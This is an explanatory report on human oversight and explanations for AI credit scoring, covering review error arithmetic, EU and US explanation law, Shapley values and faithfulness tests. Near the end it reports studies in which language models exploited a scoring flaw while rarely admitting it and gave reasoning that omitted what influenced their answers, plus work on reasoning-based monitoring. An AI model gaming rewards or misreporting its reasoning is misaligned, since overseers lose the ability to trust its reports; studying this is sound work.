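In general, if the model's error rate is e, the share of errors that reviewers correct is c, and the share of correct decisions that they make wrong is w, the final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. Review reduces errors only if ec is larger than (1 − e)w. At an error rate of 10%, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, but the officers in the example are only eight times as likely to do so.

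This becomes harder as the model improves. If the provider cuts the model's error rate to 5%, the same officers raise it to 7.75%. If the model were wrong 20% of the time, they would lower the error rate to 16%. Evidence that review helped with an older version of a model therefore doesn't show that it helps with a more accurate one.

The bank could instead send officers only the decisions the model is least certain about. Suppose the 200 least certain decisions contain 60 of the 100 errors. Officers with the same abilities would correct 24 errors and wrongly change seven correct decisions, leaving an error rate of 8.3% with a fifth of the work. This depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong, which the bank has to test.

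The two-person rule for biometric identification involves a similar trade-off. Suppose each reviewer rejects 40% of false matches and 5% of true ones. If the reviewers judge independently, a false match gets past both 36% of the time, compared with 60% for a single reviewer. But together they also reject almost 10% of true matches. The extra rejections may well be worth it when a false match could get an innocent person stopped or searched. Independence matters because a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has confirmed the match is more likely to agree. Where errors are dangerous and time is short, the EDPS recommends parallel reviews, in which neither person knows the other's decision.

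The number of errors also doesn't show how serious they are. If the officers' 40 corrections keep creditworthy families from losing a mortgage and their 45 mistakes concern small overdrafts, the review may be worthwhile despite the higher error rate. An assessor should ask for figures by type of error.

The bank officers in the example agreed with the model in 91.5% of cases. According to the EDPS, external auditors of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Neither figure measures how often people were right when they disagreed with the algorithm. The bank's officers were right in 40 of their 85 disagreements. To calculate this, the bank needs to log both the model's proposal and the officer's final decision, as AESIA recommends, and later find out who was right.

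### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of gathering evidence on oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that overseers have been told about automation bias and trained, and that there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers measure whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

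*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) goes beyond the wording of the Act in its checklist for recruitment software. The questions cover whether more than one person oversees each case, whether the screen offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction, and whether disagreements between people and the AI system are used to update the system. A provider that has never thought about its interface will struggle to answer them. However, a provider can answer yes to every question even if its customers' staff miss almost all of the system's errors.

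No checklist can be complete, since an auditor could always add another item, such as a maximum length for an overseer's shift. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

Experiments can measure whether human oversight works, but they are expensive and need people trained in psychology or a similar field. A result from one bank may not apply to another with different staff, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test when the model or the team changes. Small companies will find this testing hardest. Some questions also have no agreed right answer. If two definitions of fairness conflict, a researcher can't score an officer's decision as fair or unfair without choosing between them.

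It seems better to choose between a checklist and an experiment according to the ability being assessed. Langer and colleagues suggest turning to experiments when a checklist does not give a clear result, but even a superficial checklist can give a very clear result. An assessor can inspect and try out a stop function in an afternoon, and can check an officer's authority through interviews and past overrides. Whether officers notice a bad score should be tested by experiment, at least in uses where a mistake would be serious.

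Such an experiment needs a comparison group that decides without the model. Suppose officers approve 35% of bad applications when the model wrongly recommends approval. Not all of this is automation bias, because they might have approved some of the applications anyway. If a similar group without the model approves 20% of the same applications, the model's advice accounts for the other 15 percentage points. Where time allows, the bank can also have officers record their own decision before they see the score. If an officer then changes the decision, the change shows the model's influence in that case.

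### Planting errors

To test whether overseers catch errors, the tester needs to know which outputs are wrong. AESIA recommends that providers include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In AESIA's example, software that assesses applications for public aid proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to spot this, mark the output as wrong and enter the right amount. The deployer runs the test before the system goes into use and again as training. Such training may also reduce automation bias. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less of it.

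AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live operation could turn into a real one. In security screening, by contrast, X-ray software inserts fictional threats into images at unpredictable moments during normal work and immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed each one. This test is more realistic, since people who know they are being watched may be more careful than usual. A bank could do the same with invented applicants, provided its software blocks any payment to them and keeps them out of the model's training data.

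The result depends on which errors are used, since almost anyone will notice an income of €300,000 for a part-time cashier, while a plausible but undeserved low score for a self-employed applicant is much harder to spot. The model's own past errors make good test cases because they are as subtle as the ones officers will meet.

The test needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate, but they must be rare enough to resemble normal work. If an officer catches 20 out of 50, the detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. Fewer errors would make the estimate very imprecise. But if one file in four contains an error, officers will become suspicious and do better than in normal work, where errors are rare and attention slips. At a more realistic rate of one in 100, planting 50 errors takes 5,000 files, which one officer reviewing 28 a day would need about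 180 working days to finish. Ten officers sharing the files would need about 18 days, but the result would be usable only for the team, not for each officer.

The tester also has to measure how often officers change correct outputs, because officers can introduce more errors than they correct. AESIA's description of the forced error mode does not cover this. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and officers correct 40% of its errors, review helps only if they change fewer than about 4.4% of correct outputs. If officers changed ten of 200 correct outputs in a test, the measured rate would be 5%, but the confidence interval would run from about 2.7% to 9%, so the tester could not tell whether review helped the bank.

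### What experiments have found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. A bank could act on the first finding by asking its officers for a short reason whether they approve or override an AI recommendation. Requiring a written justification only for overrides, when approval takes one click, steers them towards approval.

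In medicine, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of the errors, it does not mean that the clinicians followed bad advice almost half the time, or that they would have done better alone. For example, if AI assistance had reduced errors from 20 to 11 per 100 scans, and five of the 11 came from trusting the AI, the share would still be about 45%, even though the AI had nearly halved the errors.

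In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Both beginners and experienced radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

Other evidence is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and often no relevant knowledge. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no reason to check the AI's advice carefully.

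Experiments on online workers probably overestimate the problem among loan officers, who know their job and have a reason to get it right. But study participants rarely have a queue of 600 applications or a manager who dislikes overrides, so even a study of experts may underestimate the problem in daily work.

The study closest to a bank's situation is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It examined whether human overseers prevent discrimination, using an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some got no AI recommendations, while others got them from either a system designed to be fair or a biased one. The researchers then held interviews and workshops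 to find out why people had decided as they did.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the results, reports that the overseers were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its developers had programmed it for fairness. An earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), reported that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. These findings are compatible, since people who pay little attention to advice will not distinguish well between good and bad advice. They also suggest that automation bias was not the main problem, and that warning these professionals against trusting the AI too much would have done little.

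The EDPS reports that the participants also tended to put their company's interests, stated or implied, ahead of fairness. Human review may then add the employer's preferences to the AI's errors. A test of oversight should therefore include biased recommendations and break down the results by group. Suppose officers correct half of the wrong refusals for men but only a fifth of those for women. The overall correction rate might look acceptable, but the reviews would widen the gap between the two groups.

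Researchers know less about how to improve human oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people made judgments with help from an AI system they knew was usually right. It concludes that giving people in this position meaningful assistance is not trivial. Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they can either increase or reduce reliance on wrong outputs.

### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

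In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Such policies expect people to catch an algorithm's errors, but the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The promise of a human safeguard also lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm that it would otherwise have had to repair or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to notice. Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before using the algorithm.

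The EDPS gives two examples of human oversight failing. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of which were unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, officials were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many passed them on without a proper review because management had set targets for the number of notices.

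One reply is that the AI Act does not let oversight replace other safeguards. Under Article 14, oversight deals in particular with risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements, including those on accuracy and data, so a provider can't excuse an inaccurate model by saying that a loan officer reviews its decisions. This answers only part of the objection, because Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a provider could argue that a lower level is appropriate when an officer reviews every decision. That argument is wrong if officers correct 40% of the model's errors, spoil 5% of its right decisions, and the model's error rate is below about 11%, because their review then adds more errors than it removes.

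The EDPS largely agrees with Green about what is wrong with human oversight, but wants to repair it rather than make it less central. It adopts four conditions from earlier research: overseers need the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit their role. It also presents legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers will sometimes be wrong or biased. Laux would rotate overseers, have several people share decisions, let those affected go to court, and publish tests of how well the oversight works. Publishing these tests comes close to Green's own demand for evidence, and the two positions differ mainly on whether the evidence has to exist before anyone uses the system.

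Human review also has purposes other than catching errors. An applicant can tell a loan officer that three missed payments fell during a hospital stay, which the model has no field for. The applicant also gets someone who has to answer for the decision. An error rate from a test may not capture these benefits, and they disappear if the officer has only four minutes for each file.

Green's empirical claim is probably too broad, because studies of experts doing realistic work find less automation bias. His argument about institutions is stronger, because it applies wherever nobody has tested the oversight, however capable the overseers are. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no measure of effectiveness. A provider that wants to count review by loan officers as reducing risk should therefore have to show the error rate with and without the review.

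## What explanations are owed, and how they are checked

Loan officers need an explanation of a score to review it, and refused applicants need one to dispute the decision. EU law sets three duties to meet these needs, and a bank can meet one and fail the others. Article 13 of the AI Act covers what the provider must tell the bank, and Article 86 covers what the bank must tell the applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that a machine makes about them.

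### Three duties in EU law

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, a provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. For credit scoring, this duty starts on 2 December 2027. The provider fulfils much of it through the instructions for use, for example by explaining what risk of default each score represents. The instructions must also describe any system features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore does not clearly require a reason for each score, and it does not entitle the applicant to any information.

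Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. According to the *Article 86* page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article has no start date of its own, but it depends on the Annex III list, and the main requirements for the uses on that list begin in December 2027.

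Article 22 of the GDPR bars organisations from leaving decisions that significantly affect people entirely to a machine, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by the person's explicit consent. If a bank relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

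| | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Provider | Deployer | The organisation that controls the data processing |
| Who benefits | Deployer | Person affected | Person affected |
| Human involvement | Irrelevant | The right applies even if a person decides | The decision must be solely automated |
| Content | How to interpret and use the output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic involved, and a way to contest the result |

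Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. It matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, because the bank can then argue that the decision was not solely automated, so the GDPR right does not apply.

### When a score counts as a decision

That argument weakened in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

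The German court that heard the case saw that if only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

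The SCHUFA ruling sets no percentage for "strongly", but an assessor can check the bank's logs for evidence. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off and officers approve 15 of them. The bank refuses 98.5%, which looks very much like the SCHUFA case. If officers approve 300, the score plays a smaller part. The assessor should calculate the refusal rate for low scores alone, because a high rate of agreement between officers and the score across all applicants may come mostly from good applicants whom everyone would approve.

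SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender. If a bank instead runs its own model and an officer signs off each refusal, an applicant who relies on the GDPR may have to show that the officer's part was a formality, which Article 86 does not require.

### What the applicant can demand

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but CK received nothing more and went back to court to have the ruling enforced.

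The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who proposed that the company give CK the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her verify all this, the expert proposed that the company also disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU confirmed a "genuine right to an explanation", but it did not adopt the expert's list. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this requirement, and the company has to explain even if its model is complicated. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The court's press release, *Automated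 credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter. There were signs that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK false information, since it sent her information showing very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy. The court held that if the Vienna court confirmed this difference, the company would have to explain it to her as part of what it owed her.

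Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret, but the ruling found that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

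This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves applicants dependent on others to check their explanations. CK can understand a short explanation but would need something like the expert's list to check it. An authority can check it because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs. A bank should therefore keep a full technical record for each short letter so that an authority could recalculate the result.

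The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the same reasoning should apply to Article 86. It says an explanation must let people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as poor validation or missing human oversight, because otherwise their right to complain to a market surveillance authority is of little use. The court interpreted the GDPR right by its purpose, which supports BEUC's approach. But Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a duty to disclose validation results is hard to infer from that wording. BEUC has a stronger case in asking for guidelines, including a short deadline for banks to justify a refusal to explain.

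### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down a consumer to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, according to the rule's text as quoted on BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff.

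Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, for example, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary does not set a number of reasons, but it states that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

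The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant with this letter knows which data to check for errors, but not what would have changed the result. The counterfactual the EU court suggested in CK's case would be more informative.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In circular 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately reflect the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

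The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents because it opposed guidance not issued as a regulation, without criticising any specific interpretation. The commentary still requires accurate reasons, so a lender that ticks the nearest box on a sample form when the real reason isn't listed takes the same legal risk as before the withdrawal.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend this. A woman who learns that "length of residence" counted against her can therefore no longer challenge the refusal under Regulation B based on the factor's unequal effect alone.

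### Models that need no separate explanation

Explanations are easiest to check when they come from an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow its calculation. A bank using a scorecard might start every applicant at 600 points, deduct 40 for debts above half of annual income and 25 for each missed payment, and refuse anyone below 550. An applicant with high debts and two missed payments gets 510 and is refused. The bank can show which deductions made up the 90 points, and an assessor can repeat the sum by hand.

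Small decision trees work similarly. But a scorecard with 200 entries is interpretable only in theory, and even a short one can contain a proxy for something else, such as a postcode that largely reflects ethnicity.

When a model is too complex to follow, developers can add a method that explains its outputs afterwards. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the factors that went into it. One popular method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced another, SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain.

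### A Shapley calculation

Suppose a model uses two factors, debt and payment history. It predicts that an applicant's risk of default is 10% given neither factor, 25% given only her debt, 15% given only her payment history, and 40% given both. The method has to divide the 30-point increase from 10% to 40% between the two factors.

Each factor's contribution depends on the order in which the model receives the factors, so the method calculates the contribution for every order and takes the average.

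| Order | Points from debt | Points from history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 25 − 10 = 15 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| History first | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

Debt receives 20 points and history 10. Alone, debt would add 15 points and history 5. The other 10 arise only when high debt and missed payments occur together, and the method splits them equally. The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the model makes it more correct than another split.

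With n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is the sum of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over all sets S of the other factors, where v is the prediction when the model is given only the factors in the set. With 20 factors, there are 2²⁰ sets to evaluate, which is more than a million. Software therefore often estimates the values from a sample, although exact shortcuts exist for some types of model, such as decision trees.

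A model normally needs a value for every factor, so when someone's debt is left out, the software fills in values from a comparison group. The average prediction for that group is the baseline. The 10% above might be the average for all applicants. The bank could instead compare the applicant with people it only just approved, whose average predicted risk is 5%. Suppose these people have more debt than the average applicant but rarely miss a payment.

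| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with narrowly approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor known | 10% | 5% |
| Debt alone | 25% | 15% |
| History alone | 15% | 20% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| Share of debt | 20 points | 15 points |
| Share of history | 10 points | 20 points |

The model and the applicant are the same, but payment history is now the main reason because her missed payments stand out more among people who rarely miss any. Neither result is wrong, since each comes from comparing her with a different group.

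US lenders face the same choice of comparison group. The CFPB commentary lets them compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people at or just above the passing score or all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore lawfully put different reasons first. An assessor should ask which group the lender uses, why it chose that group and whether it has changed it since the last audit.

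### Counterfactuals and a model's own account

A Shapley value also does not show the applicant what to change. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 6%. The woman's risk would fall from 40% to 20% with the debts of a narrowly approved applicant, to 15% with their payment history, and to 5% with both. She would need both changes to avoid refusal, but she could not work this out from the Shapley values of 15 points for debts and 20 for payment history.

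A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the data that would have reversed a decision. For a bank's refusal of credit, the change might be debts €8,000 lower and no missed payment in the past year. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), partly because a company can give one without disclosing its model. Many counterfactuals are usually possible, and the bank chooses which one the applicant sees. It might pick one that she cannot act on, such as being ten years older, or leave out one that would reveal an embarrassing factor. Even a well-chosen counterfactual may be out of date by the time she has paid off the €8,000, because the bank may have retrained the model.

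Users can also ask a large language model to explain its own output. A bank that uses one to assess loan documents could ask why it recommended a refusal and would get a fluent answer. But the model generates that answer in the same way as any other text, and the answer may not match the computation that led to the recommendation.

### Testing an explanation

To test faithfulness, a tester changes the factor ranked first in an explanation and observes the output. Suppose the bank takes 500 refused applicants and changes the value of each applicant's main factor to that of a narrowly approved applicant. If the predicted risk falls by 18 points on average, but by only 2 points when the bank changes a randomly chosen factor instead, the explanations identify something that the model relies on.

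Replacing one factor at a time, as this test does, can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and a model may behave oddly on such cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated by race on real cases but relied on harmless factors for the artificial cases that the explanation software generated. The explanations therefore pointed to the harmless factors. An assessor who suspects bad faith should also test with real applications.

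Developers can also check an explanation method by training a model on data with a known rule, such as refusing everyone whose debts exceed half their income, and seeing whether the method finds the rule. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues instead replaced what image-recognition models had learned with random numbers. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced much the same highlights as before, so those highlights could hardly have shown what the models had learned.

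Stability is easier to measure. If the software explains the same application 100 times and lists debt first 70 times and payment history first 30 times, the reason in the refusal letter depends partly on chance. Larger samples reduce this variation. Fixing the software's random numbers makes the letters consistent but only hides the problem, so the tester should vary them. The tester should also make tiny changes to the application, such as adding one euro of income, and compare the explanations. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since software that gave debt as the main reason for every refusal would get a perfect stability score.

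How useful an explanation is depends on its audience. For loan officers, the bank can run the planted-error experiment described earlier with and without explanations, and compare how many errors the officers fix and how many right decisions they change. For applicants, it could add another person's loan default to some fictional files, write the usual refusal letters and count how many readers notice the error. If few do, the letters fail at one of their main purposes, even if they are faithful.

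### Disagreement between methods

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, including about which factors mattered most. When asked how they dealt with such disagreements, many data scientists said they relied on rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

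LIME and SHAP can be expected to disagree sometimes, because LIME describes how the model behaves near one applicant, while SHAP compares her with a baseline. Even one method can reverse its ranking, as the Shapley example shows. A bank could exploit this by trying several methods and using the one that gives the least awkward reasons. It can avoid suspicion by fixing the method, the comparison group and the number of samples before release, just as a provider should set accuracy thresholds before a test. An assessor can then run a second method on a sample of refusals and examine the cases where the main reasons differ.

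### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations do not reliably make people better at using AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, an analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The tasks varied widely, so explanations may have helped in some experiments and done harm in others, even though their average effect was near zero.

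Some experiments suggest how explanations can do harm. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, which is a form of automation bias. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reported experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model with its workings displayed were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

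The result suggests that people who understand a system may still fail to catch its errors. A loan officer could pass a test on how the scorecard works and still miss an absurd score.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in five studies where 731 participants solved mazes with AI help. How much people relied on wrong advice depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money they could earn by being right. This suggests that a bank should link each reason to its source. If the reason is "Default recorded in March 2023", with a link to the entry, an officer can discover in a minute that the default belongs to someone else, which a bar chart of Shapley values wouldn't show.

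### Whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

Researchers test a language model's account of its reasoning by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the account mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

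The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Planted hints are artificial, so rates for ordinary questions may differ. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested for the problem without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models questions in pairs, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model did poorly on the test with hints. A single figure for a model's "faithfulness" would be misleading,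 because the two tests measure different failures.

Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that observers who could read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour better than those who saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning generally made detection easier. Reasoning that reveals problems only some of the time still helps a monitor, but a refused applicant needs the reasons given in their own case to be right.

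All these models are now old, and a bank would have to test the one it uses. It could take 500 loan files, change only the applicant's first name or nationality, and count how often the recommendation changes. It would also have to run the unchanged files several times, since some recommendations vary by chance. If changing the nationality alters recommendations more often than rerunning the unchanged files does, and the written reasons never mention nationality, the bank cannot use those reasons in its letters and has a discrimination problem that they would have hidden.

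### ISO/IEC TS 6254 and prEN 18229-2

Published standards give assessors little guidance on how faithful or stable an explanation must be. The main international document on explainability is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines explainability as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. This definition makes it hard to set a single pass mark, because an explanation that satisfies a bank's validators may be useless to an applicant.

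The specification sorts methods by audience, scope, completeness, depth and form, with forms ranging from numbers and text to examples and interactive tools. It covers interpretable models, explanations added afterwards and methods that build explanations into a system's design. It also covers explainability from a system's first plans to its retirement, and has a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. An annex lists limitations, which in the March 2025 ISO/IEC draft included confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. This fits the experiments in which explanations made people accept wrong advice.

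TS 6254 helps a bank choose an explanation method and describe its choice. However, its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on when they apply, and it sets no pass mark. A provider that claims to "comply with TS 6254" has therefore not shown that its explanations are faithful.

The European draft prEN 18229-2 is closer to the AI Act because it covers transparency and is meant for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN lists a draft edition dated January 2027, although the project page still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness". The abstract describes requirements and guidance for all sectors and includes no pass mark. A numerical threshold for explanations would be surprising in a standard that covers credit scoring, exam marking and medical devices. Even a final version cited for Article 13 would not determine what a bank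 owes an applicant under Article 86 or the GDPR.

For now, the provider or the bank has to set its own criteria. Reasonable criteria for a scoring model would specify the audience and the explanation method. They would also set in advance how often the main reason may change between runs, and how much the output must change when a tester alters the factor given as that reason. Financial supervisors add their own expectations for banks.

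### Whether opaque models should be barred from high-stakes use

Because explanations often fail these tests, one response is to stop using models that need them. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes that complex models are generally more accurate. With structured data and meaningful factors, careful developers can often build an interpretable model that does as well.

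In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which teams had to build a complex model from home-loan data and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. Rudin and Radin reported in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that it was about as accurate as the complex models.

The opposing view is that good test results matter more than understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on evidence that it worked, before anyone knew how. A patient may reasonably prefer an accurate diagnosis without reasons to a less accurate one with reasons. A similar idea appears in the history of the AI Act. According to Griesel and Matschak's *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (2025), the Commission's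 expert group considered that intensive testing could make up for a lack of human supervision.

Testing can show that a model wrongly refuses few people, but not whether a particular applicant is one of them. Even a very accurate model will refuse her if her file contains someone else's default. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because doctor and patient both want the treatment to work, while a bank may profit from a factor that the applicant would have good reason to contest. The law has largely settled the question for credit, since EU and US rules both require reasons however accurate the model is.

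Neither requires an interpretable model, however, and a complete ban on opaque models would have drawbacks. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 250 creditworthy people where the best interpretable one refuses 300. A ban would deny loans to 50 more creditworthy people in order to give those refused a more trustworthy letter of explanation. For tasks such as reading scans or payslips, there may be no interpretable model of comparable quality, so assessment has to rely mostly on testing.

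Much of the dispute thus depends on the size of the accuracy gap, which a provider can measure. A provider that wants to use an opaque model for credit scoring should have to build a serious interpretable one as well, test both on the same applicants and put the results in the technical documentation. If the gap is within the margin of error, as Rudin's work suggests it often will be for this kind of data, the provider has no good reason to choose the opaque model. If the gap is large, the provider can argue for the opaque model, but it should also have to show that the reasons in the refusal letters pass a faithfulness test.

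## What financial supervisors require

Under the AI Act, a provider selling an opaque scoring model has to consider how it affects applicants. The bank that uses the model also answers to a financial supervisor, which mainly wants to know whether a bad model could lose the bank a lot of money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and too few people challenged the results. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, gives this as the reason US regulators issued SR 11-7 in 2011. That guidance shaped model risk management, banks' practice of inventorying, validating and monitoring the models they rely on.

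### How a bank manages one model

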